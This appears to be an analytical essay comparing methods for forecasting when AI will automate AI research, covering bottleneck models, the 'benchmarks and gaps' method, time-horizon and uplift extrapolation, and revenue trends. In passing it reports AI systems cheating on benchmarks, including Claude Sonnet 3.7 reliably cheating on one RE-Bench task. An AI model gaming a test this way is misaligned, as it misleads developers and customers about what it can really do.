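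Nobody knows whether this formula is flexible enough or too flexible. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ between computing power and research labour in two ways. In the baseline estimate, the two are strong substitutes. In the second, which allows for the growing cost of experiments on the largest AI models, σ falls to about 0. If the second estimate is right, a shortage of chips could hold back even AI systems that had every capability a researcher needs.

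### A model with two kinds of research taste

Most models of automated research treat research taste as a single ability. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), published on the discussion site LessWrong, models it as two parts, one easy to supervise and one hard to supervise.

In the model, researchers run small experiments, try the best result at full scale, and hope the improvement they measure there makes the AI system better in ways that matter. "Transfer" is the share of a small-scale gain that survives at full scale. "Validity" is how well the measured gain corresponds to real value. Suppose a new method improves a small model's score by 10%, 80% of that gain survives at full scale, and half of what survives is real. The true gain is 10% × 0.8 × 0.5, or 4%. Perfect transfer would raise it to only 5%, and perfect validity would raise it to 8%.

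AI systems can practise predicting whether a small-scale result will transfer, because a full-scale run soon shows whether they were right. They get much less feedback when judging whether a score is valid. A score may rise because the model has found a way to cheat, and the company may not discover this until customers use the model for real work. Patel's optimism about AI research rests mostly on predicting transfer, while Cindy Wu's objection to that optimism concerns judging validity.

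The model measures taste in standard deviations of human ability. Improving by 3 standard deviations would take an average researcher to roughly the top one in 700, while improving by half a standard deviation would take them only to about the top 31%. In the AI Futures Project's model, which ronbodkin adapted, taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin keeps that rate for transfer but lowers it to 0.5 for validity.

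This one change moves the forecast for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks from June 2027 to February 2029. Counting from the post's publication in November 2026, the wait grows from about 7 months to 27. The wait is only about four times as long, even though validity improves six times more slowly, partly because the rates apply to years of progress at the 2025 pace. The rest of research is speeding up, so AI systems get through several such years in one calendar year.

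The rate of 0.5 is an assumption, since nobody has measured validity over time. There is better evidence that some such difference exists. AI systems did well at designing studies in the tests by Jaffe and Sherburn and by Hall and Myers, but less well at choosing questions. They also did less well at judging proposals in Baig and colleagues' test. None of these tests measures validity itself. The model is therefore most useful for showing how much the forecast depends on this unknown rate. In the model, a single weakness that improves slowly is enough to delay the forecast by 20 months.

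### Can faster research remove the obstacle?

A missing capability is itself a research problem, so AI that speeds up the rest of research may help people solve it. If a gap would take ten years to close at the old pace, research that goes five times as fast would close it in two. But if four of those ten years are spent waiting for results from real use, which AI can't speed up, the bottleneck formula applies here too, and closing the gap takes 4 + 6/5, or 5.2 years.

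In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some of the tasks, but progress can keep accelerating if their share shrinks fast enough. Using the lengths of 96 METR tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of AI systems' time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could still do. If that share starts at 10%, it falls to 4% after one doubling and 1.6% after two. The maximum speed-up then rises from 10 times to 25 times and then to about 62 times, even if the tasks are perfect complements, meaning that more of one can't make up for less of another.

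Acceleration in this model also requires the computing power AI needs per task to fall quickly, because otherwise a fixed number of chips must cover more and more tasks. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Reducing AI's computing needs was the harder condition to meet in 80% of them, so human-only tasks were usually not the main obstacle. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as a probability, and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

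When the missing capability is unidentified, the model's more serious flaw is its assumption that only length makes a task hard for AI. If AI lacked an ability that has little to do with length, it could remain unable to do some work however long its time horizon became. If AI could never do 1% of the work, the speed-up could never exceed 100 times with perfect complements, or 10,000 times at σ = 0.5. Research would still need people in either case, but the acceleration could be enormous.

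Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help much more with some parts of training than with others. They think this is likely to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up while AI improves the parts that are easy to check, then stalls on the rest. Some of the easy-to-check parts also have natural limits. For example, if code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, AI can make it at most twice as efficient.

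They also estimate that AI research could keep accelerating without more people or chips if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made it at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain per point since the launch of coding agents is 9%, although it seems to be rising.

A temporary acceleration can look much like a lasting one at first. Suppose that training a model costs 100 units, that AI halves 95 of them every year, and that it can't reduce the other 5. The total falls to 52.5 after one year and 28.75 after two, so training becomes 1.9 times cheaper in the first year and 1.8 times in the second. Someone watching only the total would see a nearly steady halving. In the sixth year, training becomes only 1.2 times cheaper, because by then most of the remaining cost is the part AI can't reduce.

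## Can the gaps be listed and added up?

If forecasters can name most of what AI still lacks, they can estimate how long each missing capability will take to arrive and add up the times. Lifland and Jurkovic did this in April 2025 with a method they called "benchmarks and gaps", as part of the research behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over its own development. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, applied the same method with its own numbers.

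The method forecasts when the superhuman coder will arrive. That milestone covers only coding, so autonomous AI research could arrive later than the total suggests. The same forecast included a simpler method, which extrapolated time horizons without listing gaps.

### The starting point

Lifland and Jurkovic started from RE-Bench because its tasks resemble what engineers at AI companies do. METR built it from seven open-ended problems, such as fine-tuning the small language model GPT-2. On each problem, the starting code scores 0 and a solution by human experts scores 1. Lifland and Jurkovic used only five, because AI systems could do well on one by luck and Claude Sonnet 3.7 reliably cheated on another. They set the saturation point at 1.5, roughly the average score they thought the best person could reach in eight hours.

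Real research engineering is harder than RE-Bench, whose tasks need little background knowledge and let anyone attempting them check their score at any time. In METR's original study, AI agents checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times. An AI system could therefore saturate RE-Bench and still be unable to work in a large codebase or without a score to guide it.

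An S-shaped curve through the best scores so far reached 1.5 in 2026, but Lifland and Jurkovic used their own judgement of when saturation would occur in their simulation. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, with a median around the end of 2026. Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026, with a median around the start of 2026.

By the end of 2025, the best reported score was 1.13, from Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares this with the median prediction of 1.1 in a survey of 421 forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had expected faster progress. Their organization's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that this was their worst question relative to the other forecasters.

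Progress was then very fast. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists results on a pass/fail scale, where passing means doing about as well as the average person does in eight hours. Gemini 3 Pro passed 35% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, passed 97%. This doesn't establish that Opus 4.6 would average 1.5, which is a much higher standard than passing. But Lifland had guessed that a system able to saturate RE-Bench would succeed at about 60% of eight-hour tasks. By the rough rule from the email example, Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon gives it 12:8 odds of success on such tasks, or a 60% chance. So AI systems probably reached the starting point around February 2026 or soon after.

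### From saturation to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic then listed what a system that had saturated RE-Bench would still lack. They arranged the gaps as a series of milestones, each of which adds a difficulty to the one before. The table shows the median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | What the AI system must now do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
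| Time horizon | Complete coding projects that take people weeks, with clear instructions and automatic tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Make large changes to files totalling over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Work on the actual projects of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
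| Cost and speed | Run as 30 agents per human engineer, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Do anything else a superhuman coder must do | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum** | | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

The order of the milestones prevents double counting. Suppose AI systems will be able to complete long projects 10 months from now and work without tests 12 months from now. Developers work on both problems at once, so the systems will have both abilities after 12 months, not 22. The table would list a gap of 10 months followed by a gap of 2 months.

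The time-horizon row has the most data behind it. In Lifland's median estimates, the 80% time horizon grows from about 2.7 hours at saturation to about 90 hours. This takes five doublings, or 15 months if each takes 3 months. The simulation also allowed for doublings that get faster or slower, and its median was 18 months.

The other rows depend more on judgement. In the row for engineering complexity, the files an AI system has to work with become 25 times as long and the number of lines it has to change doubles. Lifland guessed that this was like making a project four times as large, which would take two doublings, or 6 months. He then halved that to 3 months because nothing else about the task gets harder at this step.

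Jurkovic's median estimate for feedback loops was 3 months, which is shorter than his own calculations suggested. He thought letting a system make several attempts and keep the best-scoring one was worth 4 to 8 months of progress on RE-Bench, and that this was about a third of the gap, which makes the whole gap 12 to 24 months. Systems that could handle very long projects would already have closed about half of it, leaving 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic also compared METR's messier tasks with its cleaner ones and found that performance on the longer messy tasks was about 7 months behind. He called his median mostly an intuitive guess. One reason he went lower was that training on easily checked tasks might also help with other tasks.

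The biggest disagreement with FutureSearch was over this row. Dan Schwarz, who worked on the company's forecast, argued that if a software task takes a person six months, and researchers need that long to produce training examples or check the results, training an AI system to do the task can hardly take much less time. This seems a good reason to expect a delay of at least several months, but it is a weaker reason to expect 18 months, since developers can check many tasks at the same time and checking is often quicker than doing the work.

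The models did worse when Jaffe and Sherburn hid how the score worked. This gives some support to FutureSearch's emphasis on feedback, although those tasks tested experiment design rather than coding.

### Adding up uncertain estimates

The sum of 42.5 months is not Lifland's median for the total time, because each estimate is very uncertain and a gap can turn out much longer than its median but only a little shorter, since its length can't fall below zero.

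Suppose there are two gaps, and each is equally likely to take 1, 5 or 30 months to close. The median for each is 5 months, so the medians add up to 10. If the gaps are independent, there are nine equally likely combinations, and in five of them the total is at least 31 months. The median total is therefore 31 months. It is higher than the sum of the medians because one long gap is enough to make the total long.

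If the two gaps always take the same time as each other, the total is 2, 10 or 60 months, and the median is 10. But the chance of a 60-month total rises from one in nine to one in three, while the average stays at 24 months.

Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a correlation of 0.7 between the gaps, which is somewhere in between. Some correlation is reasonable because the gaps share causes. For example, if AI systems turn out to be bad at applying what they learn in training to unfamiliar work, they will probably take longer both to handle large codebases and to work without tests. For the six rows below time horizon, Lifland's medians add up to 24.5 months. With a correlation of 0.7, the median total is about 30 months, and the average is about 68 months because there is a small chance of very long delays.

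The simulation then converts these months into calendar time. AI speeds up research as it improves, so later gaps take less time to close than they would have at the 2024 pace. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that AI speeds up only the first half. If *v* is the speed of algorithmic progress relative to 2024, then:

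overall pace = (1 + *v*) / 2.

With Lifland's medians, *v* grows exponentially with the share of the total gap that is closed, from about 1.2 when RE-Bench is saturated to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. When half the gap is closed, *v* is about 3.2 and the overall pace is 2.1 times that of 2024. The 42.5 months take about 22 calendar months, or roughly half a calendar month for each month in the table. If RE-Bench is saturated at the end of 2026, the superhuman coder arrives in autumn 2028. The full simulation's median arrival date was December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

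These speed-ups were too optimistic. In May 2025, Lifland revised the model, partly because it had not accounted for improvements becoming harder to find, and his median moved to March 2030. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) found that the original had also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived, partly because of a bug. Correcting both problems added about two years to the forecast from the simpler time-horizon method.

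Actual progress was also slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that the speed-up from AI was behind schedule. The speed-up may have caught up somewhat since then. In the scenario, AI speeds up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues estimated for overall progress at Anthropic.

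If saturation did come in February 2026, Lifland's original medians and speed-ups would put the superhuman coder at about the end of 2027. FutureSearch's longer gaps, with the same speed-ups, would put it in spring 2029. Both dates are probably too early, because they come from adding up the medians and using the original speed-ups, which were overestimated. But knowing when saturation happened removes much of the uncertainty about the start, and most of what remains is about the gaps.

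### The row for everything else

The last row of the table, for gaps that nobody had named, makes up 13% of the total for Lifland, 9% for Jurkovic and 20% for FutureSearch. Lifland and Jurkovic gave no reasons for their numbers, and FutureSearch's published reasons were a copy of what it had written about feedback loops.

Schwarz later said that FutureSearch's main candidate for an unforeseen difficulty was communication between agents. Even on a single project, a team of AI agents has to decide which approach to try first, who does what, and how to combine the results. This is a sensible addition to the list. Once somebody has named a difficulty, it can have its own row and milestone, but the forecaster still needs an allowance for difficulties nobody has named.

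A record of past forecasts could justify a particular allowance for unnamed gaps. It would take earlier lists of gaps that AI has since fully closed, and show how much longer the milestone took to arrive. If the extra time was typically 15% of the time the named gaps had taken, Lifland's 5.5 months would be about right, since his named gaps add up to 37 months. No such record exists for anything like a superhuman coder. Without one, the allowance is a guess that all the unnamed gaps together are about as hard to close as learning to work without feedback, which Lifland put at 6 months.

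The guess is less confident than the median makes it look. Lifland's 80% interval for this row runs from 1 to 30 months. He used a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Since 80% of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its centre, the standard deviation of the logarithm is:

σ = ln(30 / 1) / (2 × 1.28) ≈ 1.33.

The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by *e*<sup>σ²/2</sup>:

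mean = 5.5 × *e*<sup>0.88</sup> ≈ 13 months.

On Lifland's numbers, the mean delay from unnamed gaps is more than twice the median. The delay has about a 28% chance of exceeding a year and a 10% chance of exceeding 30 months. On Jurkovic's numbers, the median is 3 months and the mean is about 8.

The speed-ups shrink the allowance in calendar time. If each month of progress takes half a calendar month, removing Lifland's row would bring the median case forward by less than three months, and a 30-month gap would cause a delay of only about 15 months.

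Lifland made a second, larger allowance outside the model. His overall median in April 2025 was 2030, although the simulation gave December 2028. In December 2025 he wrote that he was glad to have pushed his forecast later for "unknown unknowns", because 2030 now looked closer to the truth. The problems found by then were mostly mistakes in the model, such as the overestimated speed-ups, rather than newly discovered weaknesses in AI. An extra row for missing capabilities can't correct a simulation that closes all the gaps too quickly.

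### Objections to the method

In June 2025 a computational physicist published a critique of the forecast after going through its code. He complained that the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves, not the curve they had fitted to RE-Bench scores. The curve was also largely a guess, because Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed that scores would level off at around 2.0. If they had assumed 1.4, the curve would never have reached 1.5. When the physicist let the data determine the ceiling, the curve implied that AI systems had almost reached it.

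Lifland replied that this last result made no sense, since human experts had scored 1.0 and scores above that were clearly possible. He also defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement, but agreed that the forecast should have explained this better. This seems a fair defence of the dates, and the rapid progress of early 2026 supports it. But it means readers should have treated the dates as expert opinion rather than a trend extrapolation.

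The physicist also found that parts of the method were not consistent with each other. For example, Jurkovic expected saturation around the start of 2026, with an 80% time horizon of about 2.4 hours. But at his own estimate of 4.5 months per doubling, the time horizon would take until about the middle of that year to grow from 15 minutes to 2.4 hours. Lifland agreed that it might be better to leave RE-Bench out of the method.

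A broader complaint was that the gaps are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can check them against data. The physicist preferred simple models, because one with many adjustable numbers can produce almost any date its makers already believe in. Lifland acknowledged that having so many free choices was a reason for distrust, but thought a forecast should include every important factor, even those without good data. I think Lifland is right, because leaving a gap out amounts to assuming it will take no time to close. But listing a guess separately doesn't make it more accurate. The spread of the three forecasters' estimates for feedback loops, from 3 to 18 months, is probably a better guide to the uncertainty than the precision of any one estimate.

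It may also be hard to tell when AI has closed a gap. Lifland and Jurkovic defined each milestone so that someone could in principle test for it, but they noted that no suitable benchmarks existed. The shortage has since worsened. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), the leading models of early 2026 could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks in METR's suite. Most of those tasks are well-specified, so adding more like them would reveal little about the later milestones.

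Another critic argued that the approach has a bad record, because people keep discovering new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. People are poor judges of what a task requires, as they were with chess. The critic also pointed out that the list left out coming up with new ideas, which many people consider the most important ability AI lacks.

Lifland answered that a superhuman coder doesn't especially need new ideas, and that AI could already produce them to some extent. He also thought that earlier benchmarks had been much further from real work, so more remained to be discovered after AI passed them, though he accepted chess as a warning. His first point is right about coding, but it doesn't help forecast autonomous AI research. That forecast would need to list more gaps, including one in judging how much a result shows.

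The objection matters a great deal if new gaps are large. Suppose closing Lifland's 37 months of named gaps reveals new ones half as large in total, closing those reveals more in the same proportion, and so on. The hidden gaps then add up to 18.5 + 9.25 + 4.6 + …, or 37 months, which doubles the total. Lifland's row gives less than a 10% chance to hidden gaps that large. If each round were only an eighth as large as the last, the hidden gaps would add up to about 5.3 months, almost exactly his median. The critic's claim that new gaps keep appearing is consistent with both cases, and neither side had measured how large the new gaps are.

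### Listing the work instead

In June 2026, Epoch AI listed the tasks that make up AI research rather than the abilities AI lacks. The advantage is that anyone can observe these tasks by watching researchers work. The idea came from O*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to study automation. Its closest entry to AI researcher is so broad that it would fit almost any job done with computers.

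Epoch AI's list of over sixty tasks is much more specific. Epoch AI split up a task if its parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times. It was especially careful with decisions that need research taste, such as whether to use a promising training method on a larger scale, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to make them.

On Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, a rating of 3 means AI does large parts of a task while people direct it closely and put the pieces together. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and people supervise and approve the result. Epoch AI based the ratings on its own judgement and called them quite subjective. It suggested that companies could improve on them by surveying researchers about how much AI helps them with each task, or by sorting records of how their staff use AI.

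Such a list helps forecasters see what the existing evidence leaves out. When a benchmark score rises, they can check which tasks the benchmark covers and which nobody has tested. If 40 of the 60 tasks had no benchmark, rapid progress on the other 20 would be weak evidence that AI was close to doing the whole job. Repeating the ratings could also give forecasters a trend to extrapolate, such as the change in the share of tasks rated level 5.

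That share would be hard to interpret, however. If AI can do 57 of 60 tasks alone, it has automated 95% of the list, but the other three tasks might take up 2% of researchers' time or 40%. By the bottleneck formula, the remaining human work would limit the speed-up to a factor of 50 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. An average rating can also mislead, because it would be 4 both if AI did every task under supervision and if it did half of them alone (level 5) and only helped with the rest (level 3).

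A list of tasks can also leave out the work between them, which Narayanan expects people to keep doing. Epoch AI could add "decide what to do next" to its list, but rating that task would require watching AI systems run whole projects.

The ratings might still help people discover a missing capability that nobody has named. Suppose most tasks reach level 5 within two years, but interpreting experiments, spotting faults in training runs and deciding which methods to scale up all stay at level 3. These three tasks belong to different stages of research, but they all require judging how much a result shows. Stalling on all three would suggest that AI lacks one ability they all need, and researchers could then design a test for it.

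## Can a forecaster skip the list and extrapolate results instead?

Another way to forecast autonomous AI research is to follow one overall measure of what AI achieves and estimate when it will be high enough. Nobody has to list the missing capabilities, because whatever AI lacks should hold the measure down until developers supply it. If the measure doubles at a steady rate, the wait is:

months = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present level).

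For example, a measure that doubles every 5 months and still has to grow 8-fold to reach the threshold will take 15 months. The present level and the doubling time come from data, but the threshold is mostly a guess.

### Forecasts from computing power

The oldest forecasts of this kind extrapolated computing power. In 1988 Moravec estimated how many operations per second the brain performs and predicted AGI by 2010, a date he later moved to 2040. Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the brain. It also allowed for better algorithms, so it amounted to a forecast of effective compute. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the report's median date was 2050.

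Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, added that AI would help with the research before it could do all of it. His model divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. It estimates the effective-compute gap, which is how much more effective compute AI needs to do 100% of the tasks than to do 20%. If the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grows tenfold a year, full automation would come four years after AI can do 20% of the tasks, or sooner if AI speeds up the research in the meantime.

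Davidson's own settings gave a date of 2040. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the model points to the late 2020s or early 2030s. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Davidson wrote in *Updates from METR report* (November 2026) that AI was better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised.

Forecasters using these models never had a direct way to check how much effective compute full automation requires. The AI Futures Project now thinks trends in what AI systems can do are better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

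### Extrapolating time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known of these trends. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures come from the enlarged set of tasks that Kinniment and colleagues described in November.

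The doubling time depends on which years the forecaster counts. In January 2026, METR estimated it at 196 days counting from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. It also depends on the tasks used, since METR's older tasks gave 165 days counting from 2023.

A year later, we can see how accurate each trend was. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. The table shows where each trend would have put the best models in November 2026.

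| Trend | Doubling time | Predicted time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

The measured time horizon was about 40 hours, close to the middle trend, although METR had changed the tasks again by then. In January, Cotra had given only about a 20% chance of a time horizon above 40 hours by the end of the year.

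It is much harder to say what time horizon would be enough. If the time horizon started at 15 minutes in February 2025 and doubles every 4.5 months, it would reach Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 working months after about 45 months, in late 2028, and Lifland's threshold of 10 working years after about 73 months, in spring 2031.

The next table starts from the 40-hour figure for November 2026. Its last threshold, 125 years, was the AI Futures Project's median for the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff.

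| Threshold | Doublings needed | Months, doubling every 3.6 months | Months, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 2.6 | 10 | 19 |
| 1 working year | 5.6 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 working years | 9.0 | 32 | 63 |
| 125 working years | 12.6 | 45 | 88 |

A threshold of 125 years makes sense only as a correction for how much easier METR's tasks are than real work, since no programming project takes one person that long. If a project inside a company is as hard for AI as a METR task 33 times as long, the ratio Naam estimated for OpenAI, then AI needs a time horizon of five and a half years to complete two-month projects. By contrast, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) extrapolates the recent trend to tasks of several months by mid-2028 and notes that many AI research projects are no longer than that. This is a good reason to expect AI to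 complete many projects by then only if they are about as easy for AI as METR's tasks.

Errors in measuring the present time horizon matter less than the choice of threshold. METR bases its task lengths on people's successful attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in those lengths and for failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is about four months of progress at the current rate. Moving the threshold from 1.5 months to 125 years adds 35 months to the forecast.

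### The shape of the curve

All these calculations assume that each doubling takes as long as the last. The AI Futures Model instead lets each doubling take more or less effective compute than the one before, by a fixed ratio.

A small change in the ratio of each doubling time to the one before has a large effect on the forecast. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and the threshold is a time horizon of 125 years. If every doubling takes the same time, AI reaches the threshold in about 45 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, AI reaches it in about 26 months, and if each takes 10% more, in about 84. If doubling times kept shrinking by 10%, the time horizon would become infinite after 3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months.

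An infinite time horizon would mean only that AI succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length. The AI Futures Project expects AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of every length, so it concludes that the curve must bend upwards at some point. This reasoning doesn't establish when the bend begins. In data up to March 2025, METR found that steady doubling fitted much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

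There is also reason to expect growth in time horizons to slow, because companies can't increase their spending several-fold every year forever. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a model in which the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of computing power used for research. In that model, if computing power grew half as fast, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 7.2.

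In the AI Futures Model, changing the ratio alone could move the arrival of the AC from 2028 to 2049. The later date applies if every doubling takes the same amount of effective compute. It is much later than the table suggests, presumably because growth in computing power slows in the model and because the calculation dates from early 2026, before the latest results.

METR's data don't show which curve a forecaster should extrapolate. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the results, and all four fitted equally well. The 95% interval for reaching a time horizon of 125 years ran from June 2031 to October 2033 with steady doubling, and from July 2028 to March 2032 with an accelerating curve.

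A tenfold increase in task length may not always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI, then compared that difficulty with how long the task took people. Tasks that took people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that took 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between length and difficulty was close to regular, but the longest tasks took people only about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should stay regular beyond that. A forecast that depends on a 10-year threshold extends the relationship to tasks several hundred times as long as any in the data.

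### Extrapolating uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project adopted a different measure as its favourite, the uplift that AI gives a company's software engineers. The simple version of the method extrapolates uplift minus 1, which leaves only AI's contribution. If that contribution doubles every *d* months, the wait is:

months = *d* × log₂((threshold uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20 for the AC. AI's contribution then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. With August 2026 as the starting point, the AC would arrive in about May 2028. The table shows what happens when one estimate changes.

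| Present uplift | Doubling time | Threshold | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 |

The main advantage of extrapolating uplift is that the forecast date depends less on the choice of threshold. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the uplift that the full AI Futures Model implies at the AC, delays the date by less than 4 months. With time horizons, the difference between Lifland's threshold and Jurkovic's changed the date by 28 months.

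But the present level now matters much more. The other values in the first column all come from evidence. METR's experiment found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 in an April 2026 survey. The wait is 44 months with the lowest value and 13 months with the highest, so the forecast is about as uncertain as before.

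This is still an improvement in one respect, because a company could measure its present uplift better today, for example by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI. Nobody can run a similar experiment to find out which time horizon an AC will need.

The doubling time also comes largely from surveys. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later. AI's contribution, which is the uplift minus 1, therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, or doubled every two months. The later survey coincided with an unusually capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The AI Futures Project counted the model's capabilities as about a year's normal progress, which gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

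If employees always overstate AI's contribution by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct. If the true figures were 0.125 and 1.5, the increase would still be 12-fold. But if employees overstate the contribution more as their enthusiasm grows, the estimated doubling time will be too short. If the first figure was right and the true uplift in April was only 2, the contribution grew 4-fold, and each doubling took 3.5 months even before the correction for Mythos.

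All of this applies only to coding. To forecast autonomous AI research, the AI Futures Model adds a second stage, in which AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. How long this takes depends on how good AI's taste is when the AC arrives, how fast it improves, and how much automated coding speeds up the research. The uplift trend doesn't directly measure any of these, though in its November revision the group forecast that AI researchers of this standard would probably arrive in 2027.

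### Automating the last tasks

The full model also has to describe how the share of coding tasks that AI can do grows with capability. It uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. The share rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a ceiling *L*:

share of tasks = *L* / (1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>),

where *x* increases steadily with the logarithm of effective compute.

If the ceiling *L* were 100%, the share would approach 100% without reaching it, and people would always do some coding tasks better than AI. The AI Futures Project considers this unrealistic, so it sets *L* above 100%. A share above 100% has no meaning, and the model treats coding as fully automated once the curve crosses 100%.

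The exact ceiling matters little early in the process but a lot near the end. With a ceiling of 110%, *x* has to rise by 2.5 to take the share from 50% to 100%. With a ceiling of 101%, it has to rise by 4.6. But when the first curve reaches 50%, the second is at 46%, and nobody can measure automation precisely enough today to tell which curve AI is on.

The steepness of the curve is just as important. On a steep curve, AI masters nearly all the tasks at about the same level of capability, while on a shallow one it masters most of them and then takes much longer to master the remaining hard ones, one after another. When the model uses uplift as its input, the present uplift and its growth rate together determine both the steepness and the point of full automation. Fast growth in uplift implies a steep curve and an early AC.

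In February 2026, Kwa used similar reasoning in a model that METR (2026) described as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It predicts that AI will have automated 99% of AI research around 2032. Automation never reaches 100% in the model, so some of the work always needs people.

Numbers that Kwa gave in defence of the model illustrate the reasoning. By the bottleneck formula, an uplift of 1.6 at the start of 2026 means that *f*, the share of the work AI does instantly, was 37.5%. Suppose the share was 20% a year earlier. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the natural logarithm of the odds, *f* / (1 − *f*), rises at a constant rate. It rose by about 0.88 in that year, from −1.39 to −0.51. At the same pace it would reach 4.6, where *f* is 99%, in late 2031.

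Kwa calculated that AI on this curve would automate 95% of the research at a time horizon of 14 years, far below the AI Futures Project's median of 125 years for the AC. He took this as evidence against forecasts as late as 2049, because the recent rise was too rapid to be consistent with a long tail of hard tasks.

A member of the AI Futures Project replied that there was very little evidence about current uplift or the shape of its trend, and that Kwa's model seemed "implausibly confident" of 99% automation before 2040. They also pointed out that the figure of 1.6, which Kwa had taken from the project's website, should have been 1.8. This correction of 0.2 to one uncertain estimate moves the 99% date from late 2031 to early 2030, about 20 months earlier.

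### Extrapolating revenue

Revenue has the advantage of measuring what customers actually pay for, not just what they say is useful. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project noted that the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. Past technology industries all stopped growing long before reaching that size, but none sold something that could in principle do every job.

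The August 2026 version links revenue to capability instead of to the date. The leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the best models were gaining about 15 points a year. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. They then guessed what a company's annual revenue would be when it first built an AC. If revenue grows sixfold a year, making that guess ten times as high moves the forecast back by about 15 months.

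It is hard to see why automated coding should arrive at any particular level of revenue. Revenue can rise because a company gives more of its chips to customers or raises its prices, and most customers don't use AI for AI research. The AI Futures Project gives revenue less weight than uplift for these reasons.

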